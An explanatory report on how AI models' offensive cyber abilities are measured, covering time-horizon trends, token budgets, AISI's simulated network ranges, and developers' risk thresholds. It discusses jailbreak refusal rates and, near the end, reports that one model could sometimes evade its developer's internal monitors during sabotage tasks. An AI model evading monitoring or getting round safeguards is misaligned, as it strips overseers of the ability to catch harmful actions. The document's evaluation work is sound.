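| AISI, February 2026 | 80% | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| Peters, 2025 | 50% | about 5 months | 5.3 times |
| Lyptus Research, since 2024, in The Decoder | 50% | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| METR's software tasks, calculated by AISI | 80% | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |

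Apart from AISI's earlier figure, the estimates agree fairly well, but they all use much the same method and so could share its faults. The time a task takes people is a rough guide to how hard it is for a model, since models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly and have little trouble with others that people find difficult.

The horizons are harder to compare than the doubling times because they depend on the success rate used. Lyptus Research found that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex could complete tasks of about three hours at a 50% success rate. Their horizons would be shorter at 80%.

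### When the tasks run out

AISI's method works only if models fail some of the long tasks. When AISI published its analysis, the longest task in the suite took an expert an estimated 12 hours, and only six tasks took eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with the 2.5-million-token cap. GPT-5.5 did the same on five and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the cap.

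If a model solves every task, the data can't show the task length at which its success rate drops to 80%. That horizon might be 15 hours or 150, so AISI's chart gives the two models very long error bars at the upper end. AISI calculated the error bars by re-estimating the horizon on 1,000 random samples of its own tasks and runs. These samples reuse the same six long tasks, so the error bars don't show how a model would do on a different long task.

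AISI had only a few human timings for those six tasks, so their lengths are uncertain too. If the experts it timed were unusually slow, the horizons are too long. A different set of long tasks might have included one that the models couldn't do.

The older part of the trend is more certain. When AISI left out one model at a time, the doubling time before Mythos Preview stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Both new models beat that trend by a wide margin, but AISI couldn't tell whether they marked the start of a faster trend or a one-off jump. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into an index that doesn't depend on AISI's six tasks, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of trend. The jump was therefore probably real, although nobody can reliably express its size in hours.

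METR reported a similar difficulty later in the year in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

### How the token budget changes the score

AISI chose the 2.5-million-token cap to compare models over time, and it acknowledges that the cap understates what they can do. In a joint study, AISI and Irregular gave models much larger budgets on their private cyber tasks. Those released in or after November 2025 could productively use 10 to 50 times as many tokens as evaluators typically allowed. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

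Success rates in that study rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points for each of the 4.6 doublings. If the pattern continued, another ten points would require a budget of about 180 million tokens. Each further gain costs more than the last, but a well-funded attacker could still pay for it.

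Comparing the score at the token cap with the score at half the cap can show whether the budget is large enough. McFadyen and colleagues treat a curve as nearly flat if, at the rate of improvement between those two points, ten times as many tokens would add less than one percentage point. By this standard, all ten models they examined on AISI's 71 CTF tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at the cap of up to 100 million. The other two had levelled off. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to have reached the limit of its ability, while Mythos Preview was already completing most of the steps.

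A small token budget affects long tasks most. AISI found that the number of tokens a model needs rises roughly in line with the time a human needs, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour's work. A cap therefore cuts off attempts at the longest tasks but not the short ones, which lowers the time horizon. For one recent model, AISI found that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the horizon from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. For the best models, the horizon rose from about 2 hours to 14.

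The 14-hour figure is somewhat uncertain. Unless AISI has added longer tasks since it first described the suite, that horizon is longer than any task in it. AISI had also said earlier that horizons became impossible to calculate without the cap. Its later work uses a penalised fit, which keeps the curve from taking extreme values when there are few failures to fit. This makes an estimate possible, but the estimate probably depends partly on the penalty.

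The token budget also affects the apparent speed of progress, because newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones. For models released over the year before the study, the trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. That difference would shorten a five-month doubling time to about three months.

As the token budget grows, the cost per successful attack first falls and then rises. A model rarely succeeds with a very small budget, so each success is expensive. The cost rises again once most of the extra tokens go to attempts that have already gone wrong. AISI and Irregular found this pattern in their own results. The budget with the lowest cost per success for an attacker may therefore be smaller than the one that reveals a model's full ability, and an evaluator needs to decide which to measure.

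Published scores often lack the information needed to judge them. McFadyen and colleagues examined 61 sources that reported results on five well-known benchmarks outside cybersecurity. Of these, 42 omitted the token budget and 34 omitted the number of attempts per task.

### Other conditions that change the score

AISI's tests use a simple scaffold, and a better one can raise the score of an unchanged model. *Cybersecurity AI* (2026), written by the makers of a hacking scaffold of the same name, reports the effect of adding a component that analyses the state of an attack and gives the model strategic advice. On one exercise, the success rate rose from 13.3% to 42.9%, the cost per success fell from $2.71 to $0.12, and the expected time to a success fell from 126 minutes to 47. Multiplying those times by the success rates shows that the average attempt got slightly longer, from about 17 minutes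 to 20, so the time saved came entirely from failing less often. The makers had an interest in a good result, and a single exercise is limited evidence.

RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that people without expertise can solve all of the harder CTF tasks from an earlier study by using agents that anyone can install. In that study, such people found the tasks very difficult, even with eight hours and the best models of August 2025, which they used as chatbots. The models also improved between the two studies, so the switch from chatbots to agents explains only part of the improvement in results.

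A model's name doesn't always identify which version the evaluator tested. Developers save versions of a model, called checkpoints, as they train it, and may give evaluators more than one. AISI tested two checkpoints of Mythos Preview. The first, covered in an earlier report, never completed Cooling Tower, but the second did so in three of ten attempts.

Safeguards can change the score even more. The perfect scores on Zero Energy come from AISI tests with safeguards off. In OpenAI's own tests with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

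A refusal rate is also measured per attempt, so a 91.5% refusal rate doesn't mean that safeguards would stop 91.5% of determined attackers, who can try more than once. If every request had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, there would be a 59% chance that at least one of ten did. Real requests aren't independent, since a model that refuses once will probably refuse a similar request, and OpenAI monitors accounts for signs of misuse. An attacker would also need much more than one answer to complete an attack, which may take thousands of steps.

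### Why a failure proves less than a success

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model can do a certain task. A capable model would succeed in 30% of attempts, and an incapable one would never succeed. One success would therefore prove that the model is capable, but one failure is only weak evidence that it isn't, because a capable model would also fail 70% of the time. After one failure, the probability that the model is capable falls from 50% to 41%. After five failures in a row, it is still 14%.

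That calculation assumes a fair test. If the token budget was too small, the scaffold lacked a necessary tool, or the safeguards blocked the attempt, even five failures would leave the estimate at 50%.

A success is less ambiguous than a failure, though a faulty checker or a leaked solution can produce a false success. A real success shows only that the model can do the task under the conditions of the test. One success in fifty attempts is good evidence that the model can do the task, but poor evidence that it can do so reliably.

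A failure becomes stronger evidence that a model lacks the skill as evaluators rule out other explanations. They can raise the budget until the score stops improving, try a better scaffold, or confirm that someone else can solve the task. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at the Zero Energy range, but two other models solved it, so the task was possible. Sol is almost certainly weaker than those models at this kind of attack, but it might have succeeded with a larger budget or a better scaffold.

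## What have the UK AI Security Institute's tests found?

AISI has tested the cyber skills of AI models since 2023. It began by questioning them in a chat window, moved on to capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, and then built simulated networks, called cyber ranges, for them to attack. Because AISI gives the same tasks to many models, its results show progress more clearly than tests by different evaluators would. Between April and December 2026, models completed three of its ranges for the first time.

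### The CTF suite

AISI's CTFs belong to the "narrow suite" from which it calculates its time horizons. They cover finding and exploiting flaws, working out what compiled programs do, attacking websites and breaking encryption. The suite had 96 tasks in July 2026, but AISI uses a subset of 70 for comparisons with older models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* sorts the tasks into four levels by the experience a person would typically need:

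| Level | Experience needed | Tasks in the subset |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | A technical background but little security knowledge | 18 |
| Apprentice | 1 to 3 years in security | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | 10 years or more | 8 |

No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert tasks. AISI gave recent models five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt at the two easier difficulty levels and up to 50 million at the two harder ones.

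The score shows that Mythos Preview had many of the separate skills of an experienced attacker. It doesn't show whether the model could combine them. An attack on a real network may require dozens of steps across many machines and can take human experts days or weeks.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI built The Last Ones as a first attempt to measure that longer kind of work. The range simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. A model starts with access to the network and has to extract sensitive data from a protected internal database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

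The planned route has 32 steps, which McFadyen and colleagues group into nine milestones. The model uses a standard scaffold with common security-testing tools and can use up to 100 million tokens per run. That is far more text than a model can process at once, so the scaffold condenses earlier parts of the record during the run.

In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Most of that lead came from the three finished runs, which account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps. The seven failed runs must therefore have averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average.

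AISI judged that Mythos Preview could, on its own, attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them. The test range had no active defenders or defensive software. AISI also expected the model would have done better with more than 100 million tokens.

Cooling Tower, the other range AISI was using at the time, centres on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment in places such as factories and power stations. Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April, getting stuck in the part of the range that consists of ordinary office IT. AISI warned against taking this failure as reassurance about power stations, because the test provided little evidence about the model's ability to attack industrial equipment.

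In May, soon after the earlier failure, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview had completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six of ten. AISI concluded that a new checkpoint can noticeably change its estimate of what the best models can do, even without a new release.

### Two scores that changed between reports

Mythos Preview's reported score on the expert CTFs fell from 73% in April to 68.6% when AISI published its results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to Digital Watch, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on the same tasks, GPT-5.4 scored 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 48.6%.

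The change is probably smaller than it looks. All four percentages are consistent with five attempts at each of 21 tasks. If that was the set-up, Mythos Preview succeeded in 72 of 105 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 75. The April score of 73% would correspond to 77 successes, five more than Mythos Preview's 72. Rerunning the model or replacing a single task could easily change the count by that much.

The choice of Mythos Preview figure changes the ranking. Its 73% from April is higher than GPT-5.5's 71.4%, but AISI's own comparison puts GPT-5.5 first. The later figures are better to use because AISI reported them together, but GPT-5.5's lead of three successes in 105 attempts is too small to establish which model was better.

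GPT-5.5's result on The Last Ones rose from two completions in ten attempts to three in ten in the May report. AISI attributed Mythos Preview's improvement to the newer checkpoint but didn't explain GPT-5.5's. AISI may have run ten new attempts or changed how it counted one of the earlier attempts. Both results show that GPT-5.5 could sometimes finish the range but usually didn't.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

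Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 are closed-weight models, which people can use only through services their developers control. The developers can monitor users, ban them or withdraw the models. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run a private copy. The developer can't recall those copies, and users can remove the safeguards. AISI therefore treats the gap between open and closed models as time for defenders to prepare, using the best closed models before similar abilities become available without the same protections.

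In July 2026 AISI estimated this gap at four to seven months. It tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two Chinese models it had picked as likely to be the strongest open-weight models at release. On the CTFs, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months.

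The open models did worse on The Last Ones. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, finishing about level with Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which wasn't among the best closed models for cyber work even when it came out. AISI could not tell whether the models stalled because they lacked the skill for a particular step or because they lost track of a long plan. It gives the range results less weight than the CTF results because it has far fewer ranges than CTFs.

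Open models were much cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts help only with tasks that V4-Pro has some chance of completing, and it fell well short of completing The Last Ones.

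The gap is useful for planning but may change. The two open models matched closed models from before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 produced some of the largest jumps AISI had recorded. AISI says its result doesn't predict whether open models will make the same jump as quickly. It also made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, so it probably underestimated their capability slightly.

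### Zero Energy

AISI said in April that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to distinguish between the best models. It then built a series of harder ranges in consultation with the NCSC. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI and SpecterOps spent five months designing, building and securing it.

The range has many of the protections a careful company would use. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists separate zones for corporate, management and research systems, a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and security software on the machines. AISI gave the model the objective of gaining administrative control of the Windows systems in the research zone, with no further guidance.

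Zero Energy also differs from The Last Ones in having no planted route. AISI wanted to know whether a model could find its own way through a network that experts had designed to resist attack. Nobody had written a list of steps, and before the first success nobody could be certain that a route existed.

AISI published the results on 1 December 2026. It had tested three OpenAI models, all with safeguards off:

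| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

A twelfth run with GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an infrastructure fault unrelated to the model. GPT-5.6 Sol had come out in July, so within a few months OpenAI's models went from never solving the range to always solving it.

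GPT-6.2 Astra's median run, which used 73.1 million tokens, is a better guide to the cost of a typical attempt than its fastest run, which made many of the headlines. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes, which is useful to defenders who want to know how little time they might have to respond, though it was only the best of twelve runs.

Some press coverage compared the five hours with the five months AISI spent building the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares passing a test with building it. A useful comparison would need the time human attackers take to get through Zero Energy. AISI considers the range significantly harder than The Last Ones but can't quantify the difference.

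AISI seems to have been as surprised by how the models succeeded as by how often they did. Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the systems, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI calls this "original and experimental security research" and had not seen it in its earlier ranges. This finding is less clear-cut than the number of runs solved because it depends on AISI's interpretation of what the models were doing. But it fits the design of the test, since the network had no planted weakness and a model that could only repeat familiar techniques would probably have struggled.

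Constantin reports that AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote on X about Zero Energy that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer". AISI has raised its forecasts repeatedly in 2026 and sees no sign that progress is slowing.

### How the test conditions affect the conclusion

In the tests, two models could reliably take over one well-protected simulated network. Their success against a real company would depend partly on the safeguards, the defenders and the attacker's starting position. All three favoured the model in Zero Energy.

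Switching the safeguards back on would limit who could use the models for an attack, without changing the models' skills. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI then released the model with tighter safeguards for riskier cyber requests. OpenAI reserves a more permissive version for approved security users and continues to monitor them. The release of GPT-6 Astra had already brought stricter limits for accounts that OpenAI considered higher risk.

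A member of the public therefore can't expect to get AISI's results by using GPT-6.2 Astra to attack a company. The test better indicates what could happen if an approved user misused the model or an attacker got around the filters. It also suggests what could happen once an open-weight model reaches the same level, because its developer could not enforce any safeguards.

Zero Energy had security software that could block suspicious activity automatically, so it was better defended than The Last Ones. But no person or AI system was watching for intrusions and responding to them. AISI says the test can't show whether the models would avoid detection, keep their access or cause damage in a live network.

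This probably limits the conclusion more than the safeguards do. A typical run gave defenders 15 hours to notice GPT-6.2 Astra and nearly two days to notice GPT-6 Astra. Models that experiment on a network are also likely to leave traces when their experiments fail. Irregular's own tests suggest that GPT-6 Astra is much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at breaking into systems, but about the same at evading detection. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 100% of the challenges in finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and in 52% of the challenges involving evasion, compared with 51%.

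Defenders benefit from this only if they are on duty. A company whose security staff go home at six could miss a five-hour attack completely, and might not learn of a 15-hour one until the next morning.

AISI had meant the models to start outside the protected part of the network and work their way in, but a configuration mistake let them reach protected internal systems from the start. They had no passwords for those systems, but according to Thesis9, AISI compares their position to that of an attacker who already has a foothold.

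The mistake means that the test can't show whether the models could have broken in from outside. It has less effect on comparisons with the earlier ranges, which also start a model with access to the network. It also probably doesn't explain the gap between the models, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same range. Real companies make configuration mistakes too. AISI plans to include two tests in the next version of the range, one starting outside the network and one starting from a foothold inside it.

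Other conditions made the range easier to attack than a well-run company's network. Zorz reports that the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards, so they were more than two months out of date when AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra. A set of Windows protections was off because it didn't work well on simulated machines. The models also only had to gain control and didn't have to do anything with it.

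The network's small size could have helped the models, because they had less to search through, or hindered them, because there were fewer weaknesses to find. It had no cloud services, no real users and none of the forgotten old systems that accumulate in a large organisation. AISI acknowledges that a network without cloud services is unusual today, so the result may transfer poorly to companies that keep most of their systems in the cloud.

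The lack of internet access and human guidance held the models back, and AISI thinks a better scaffold or a larger budget could have improved the results. It describes its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling". They are a minimum for what the models can do in a range like this one, but not for their success against real companies, where a security team might stop an attack that succeeded every time in the simulation.

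Irregular judged that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that the abilities it observed did not extend to successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". AISI calls Zero Energy hardened, and the same model solved it in every completed run. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because the two evaluators may use "hardened" differently. Zero Energy also had missing updates and an accidental foothold, so it fell short of fully hardened.

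### The NCSC's response

The NCSC responded on the day AISI published its results. The response's title called them a "major step change" in offensive capability, but the NCSC did not treat them as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC thinks it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some UK company networks. It is most concerned about those that do not meet the standards of Cyber Essentials, a government scheme of basic protections, or the more demanding Cyber Assessment Framework. It adds that defenders could probably detect such attacks.

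This judgement is reasonable, although it concerns real networks, which AISI didn't test. For the weakest networks, it doesn't depend on Zero Energy, because Mythos Preview had already taken over a small, poorly defended network in April. The caveats that Zero Energy lacked updates and a security team also matter less for companies that don't install updates promptly and have no security team. The evidence is much weaker for well-defended companies, and the NCSC claims less about them.

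The NCSC's advice fits the evidence less closely. Its first priority is to reduce what an organisation exposes to the internet and to patch whatever stays exposed within hours, but Zero Energy provides little direct evidence about attacks from the internet because the models effectively started inside the network. There is still a good argument for the advice, because preventing a foothold is more valuable if a model can use one to take over the rest of a network. The NCSC also tells organisations to make sure they can detect suspicious activity, isolate affected systems and recover them, which addresses the part of an attack that AISI's range left out.

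KBY Technologies reports that the NCSC expects open-weight models to reach comparable cyber capability during 2027. AISI's July estimate that open models lag by four to seven months gives a similar date. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November 2026, so open models would match it between March and June 2027. The date could be later if open models take longer to repeat the latest jumps. They were further behind on The Last Ones than on the CTFs.

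The NCSC also believes that any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date. At that time, no publicly released model had completed even The Last Ones.

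## How do developers and governments decide that a model has reached a dangerous level?

AI developers set capability thresholds in advance, which are written descriptions of the abilities in a model that would call for extra precautions. For example, a developer might decide not to release a model that can break into well-protected networks on its own until safeguards are in place to stop criminals from using it that way. Test results are percentages scored on puzzles and simulated networks, so someone has to judge whether they show that the model has the ability described in the threshold.

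Developers publish their thresholds in documents called frontier AI frameworks. These began as company policies, but GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that they have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the developers' industry association, acknowledges that cyber thresholds can be hard to set and test.

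### From scores to a rating

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, which the company defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The theft of a few companies' payrolls with a model's help would fall far short of that threshold.

OpenAI starts rating a model with automated tests. For each test, staff set an "indicative threshold" beforehand, a score at which the model may have reached a given level. They test a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the best scaffold available, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it. They may follow up with what OpenAI calls deep dives, such as exercises led by human experts or tests by an outside firm. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, which judges whether the model has crossed a threshold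 and recommends safeguards. The company's top leadership can approve or reject those recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

The group weighs all the evidence, including how far it trusts each test, rather than relying on a single score. OpenAI calls this a "holistic judgment". It is a sensible approach, since a fixed pass mark can't allow for a contaminated test, but it makes a rating hard for outsiders to check. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the model, gives indicative thresholds for several biology tests. On one, which involves predicting whether modified virus shells will package successfully, Astra scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. The card gives no such figures for its cyber tests, so outsiders can't tell what results would have earned Astra a lower rating.

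### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI has two cyber thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it removes a bottleneck on how many attacks people can carry out. It could do this by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" (systems with decent protection), or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations.

A model reaches Critical if, without human intervention, it can find zero-days of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and develop working exploits for them. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal.

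OpenAI requires strong safeguards before it releases a model that reaches its High level. For a model that reaches Critical, it also requires safeguards during development. The 2025 framework adds that OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified those safeguards and security controls.

The boundary between OpenAI's High and Critical levels is unclear. *Strengthening cyber resilience* described High models as ones that could develop working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems, or help substantially with stealthy intrusions. By that description, a model that defeats one well-defended product could be only High. To be Critical, it would have to do the same to "many" such systems without human guidance, and OpenAI doesn't say how many.

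### The case for rating GPT-6 Astra as Critical

Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that OpenAI models' scores on a capture-the-flag exercise rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. OpenAI then began planning as though every new model could reach the High level, and in February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High.

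On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. This was weaker than saying that Astra had reached the threshold, but it was enough to justify precautions while testing continued. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to do so. It released the model two days later.

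Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench got the most attention but is probably the weakest part of the evidence. The benchmark supplies 41 known flaws along with their fixes, so it doesn't test whether a model can find new ones. OpenAI also gave full credit for a flaw if Astra ran its own code in at least one of five attempts, so a score of 100% doesn't mean that every attempt succeeded. Astra had probably also learned about some of the flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the intended flaw, recalled a different old one and used that to get in.

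OpenAI's newer version of the test, built from 20 V8 flaws that became public after Astra's knowledge cutoff, is more informative. Astra scored only 39.0%, but it also found two zero-days and used them in its attack, even though the test supplied a flaw for every task. Because the Critical definition concerns zero-days, these two discoveries probably counted for more than the percentage. However, they came from tests of a single browser engine, and the definition refers to many critical systems.

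 They came from tests of a single browser engine, however, which is a long way from many critical systems.

A second internal test, Sandbox Bench, covers a wider range of software. Its 22 challenges involve programs similar to those in OpenAI's own systems, including some that control what can leave a network. All but one of the flaws in these programs were zero-days. Astra succeeded on ten challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol on one.

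The strongest evidence comes from laboratory attacks on real products. OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser, standard research tools, internet access and up to 64 helper agents, and told it to find unknown flaws and take control. The experts supervised for safety but could not suggest ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had built a working attack that escaped the browser's sandbox, the barrier that keeps web pages away from the rest of the computer. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the released product's protections. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test on a hardened operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user's access to full control within 12 hours.

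These results fit most of the Critical definition. Astra found zero-days in hardened products and exploited them with almost no help, although a person had to notice that the browser was the wrong version. The evidence is weaker that Astra can do this to "many" products, as the definition requires. OpenAI describes one browser and one operating system in detail, and doesn't name either because users may not yet have the fixes. There was also less evidence in September that Astra could carry out a whole attack on a hardened network from a general goal, though AISI's Zero Energy results provided some in December. The rating looks reasonable, and assigning it before that evidence arrived was cautious.

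It is less clear whether OpenAI followed its own rule about halting development. In August it paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements and delayed a large training run for future versions until 28 August, but it continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. This partial halt would satisfy the 2025 rule only if OpenAI had already specified its safeguards for Critical models. The company has published a summary of those safeguards but keeps the full report internal.

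### Irregular's assessment

Irregular compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on three sets of tests:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| FrontierCyber, all challenges | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench, average success rate | 27% | 59% |
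| CyScenarioBench, solved at least once | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Atomic Challenges, solved at least once | – | 20 of 22 |

Each Atomic Challenge tests a narrow skill. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes a broader test in which the model must plan and carry out a multi-stage attack. Irregular bases the scenarios on real incidents but builds new networks for them, with monitoring tools and simulated employees whom the model may try to deceive. The firm acknowledges that these can't fully reproduce real defenders and staff.

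FrontierCyber tests models on real products, such as phones, databases and browsers. The model gets an objective, such as reading a protected file, and must work out how to achieve it. The testers don't plant flaws, though some challenges use older versions of software with known flaws. Astra's successes included running its own code on a widely used database system and altering text messages on an up-to-date phone through an app that had permission only to read them.

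Both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones. The most likely reason is that the labels are predictions. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* explains that the firm assigns them before any model attempts the challenges, based on features such as the programming language, how closely experts have already examined the code and how many steps an attack would probably need. It warns that individual predictions can be wrong. Features that make a product hard for people to attack may also matter less to a model. Sol's results barely changed across the three lower levels, so the labels were almost useless for predicting which of those challenges Sol would solve.

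Chance may also have contributed to the gap. Irregular doesn't say how many challenges each of the three lower levels contains, but together they contain 219. Even if all 219 were Medium or Hard, in equal numbers, a gap as large as Astra's nine points would arise by chance about one time in six, and with fewer challenges at those levels it would arise more often. Medium and Hard are probably best treated as one group. The Elite label seems more meaningful, because if those seven challenges were no harder than the Hard ones, Astra would have failed them all only about 3% of the time.

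None of this casts much doubt on Astra's overall improvement, since both models faced the same challenges and Astra solved two and a half times as many. It is harder to reconcile OpenAI's Critical rating with Irregular's finding that Astra never defeated a fully hardened target. Differences between the tests could explain the discrepancy. Irregular's tests had no access to the public internet, whereas in OpenAI's browser test Astra had internet access, the 64 helpers and 41 hours to work. Irregular had also turned off the sandbox in the browser that Astra successfully attacked, so the attack was not a complete break-in. Outsiders can't tell which of these differences matter without knowing which targets Irregular considered fully hardened and how long Astra spent on them.

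### Anthropic's and Google's thresholds

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has no cyber threshold. Its thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, AI systems that might sabotage the people relying on them, and the automation of research. Anthropic handles some legal requirements in separate documents, so the omission doesn't mean it ignores cyber risk. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report of that name, notes that cyber has no chapter or formal rating in that report but accounts for more of the changes than any other subject, including changes to monitoring and model security.

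Anthropic has also restricted a model because of its cyber abilities. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* reports that in April the company limited Claude Mythos Preview to a few major technology companies, after internal and independent tests pointed to large advances in finding and exploiting flaws. Acting without a threshold lets Anthropic respond to dangers it didn't foresee. But outsiders can't know in advance which results would make it restrict the next model, or accuse it of breaking a commitment if it doesn't.

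Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a single cyber threshold, "Cyber uplift level 1". A model reaches it if it gives attackers enough extra help with high-impact attacks to cause severe additional expected harm, compared with a world without generative AI. This threshold is defined by harm, whereas OpenAI's are defined by technical feats that evaluators can test directly. Harm is closer to what the public cares about, but it also depends on who the attackers are and how well their victims defend themselves.

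Google sets "alert thresholds" below the dangerous level, so that a model should trigger a warning before reaching it. If a model triggers a warning but Google judges it still far from the level, Google may move the threshold. Google acknowledges that its assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis". The framework contains rules but no test results, so it doesn't show how close Google's Gemini models are to the level. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent review, calls the update an improvement but criticizes its reliance on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

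Google and OpenAI both take competitors' models into account. Google can conclude that releasing a model would add little risk if a similar one with weaker safeguards is already available. OpenAI can relax its requirements in a similar situation, but only if it says so publicly and keeps its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. These provisions make sense for a single company, since holding back a model does little good if attackers can use another. But if every developer reasons this way, the least careful one can lower the standard for all of them.

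### Can developers judge their own models?

OpenAI chose the tests for Astra. It retired three older tests, built two of the replacements itself and changed how it graded a third, SEC-Bench Pro, after finding that the public grader made mistakes. It gave good reasons for most of these decisions, but it was deciding how to test its own product. It also decides when a model warrants outside testing.

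Outside testers aren't fully independent either, since they rely on developers for access and often for income. In its write-up, Irregular thanks OpenAI for its "commitment to testing and security" and doesn't say who paid for the work. Anthropic's policy sets a useful standard for independence. Organisations that review the company's risk reports can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and shouldn't depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their revenue. A firm that tested models only for AI developers would fail that standard. However, a leap in cyber ability wouldn't by itself trigger such a review. The policy requires one for heavily redacted reports on models that can automate AI research, or when Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, requests one.

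A developer can gain from both alarming and reassuring results, and OpenAI's announcements about Astra contained both. OpenAI called the model's abilities critical, which advertised its power, and called its safeguards sufficient, which allowed it to release the model.

In the developers' defence, nobody else has the access to do some of this testing, and developers sometimes publish findings that don't help them. OpenAI warned that its perfect ExploitBench score might be inflated, and its system card includes Irregular's finding about fully hardened targets. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's, and that Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when asked to carry out sabotage. OpenAI relies partly on such monitoring to catch harmful actions.

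These disclosures make the Critical rating fairly credible, especially since the rating delayed parts of Astra's development and AISI later supported it. The judgement that Astra's safeguards were sufficient deserves more scrutiny, because it allowed OpenAI to sell the model and much of the evidence for it is in the internal report.

### The US government's voluntary framework

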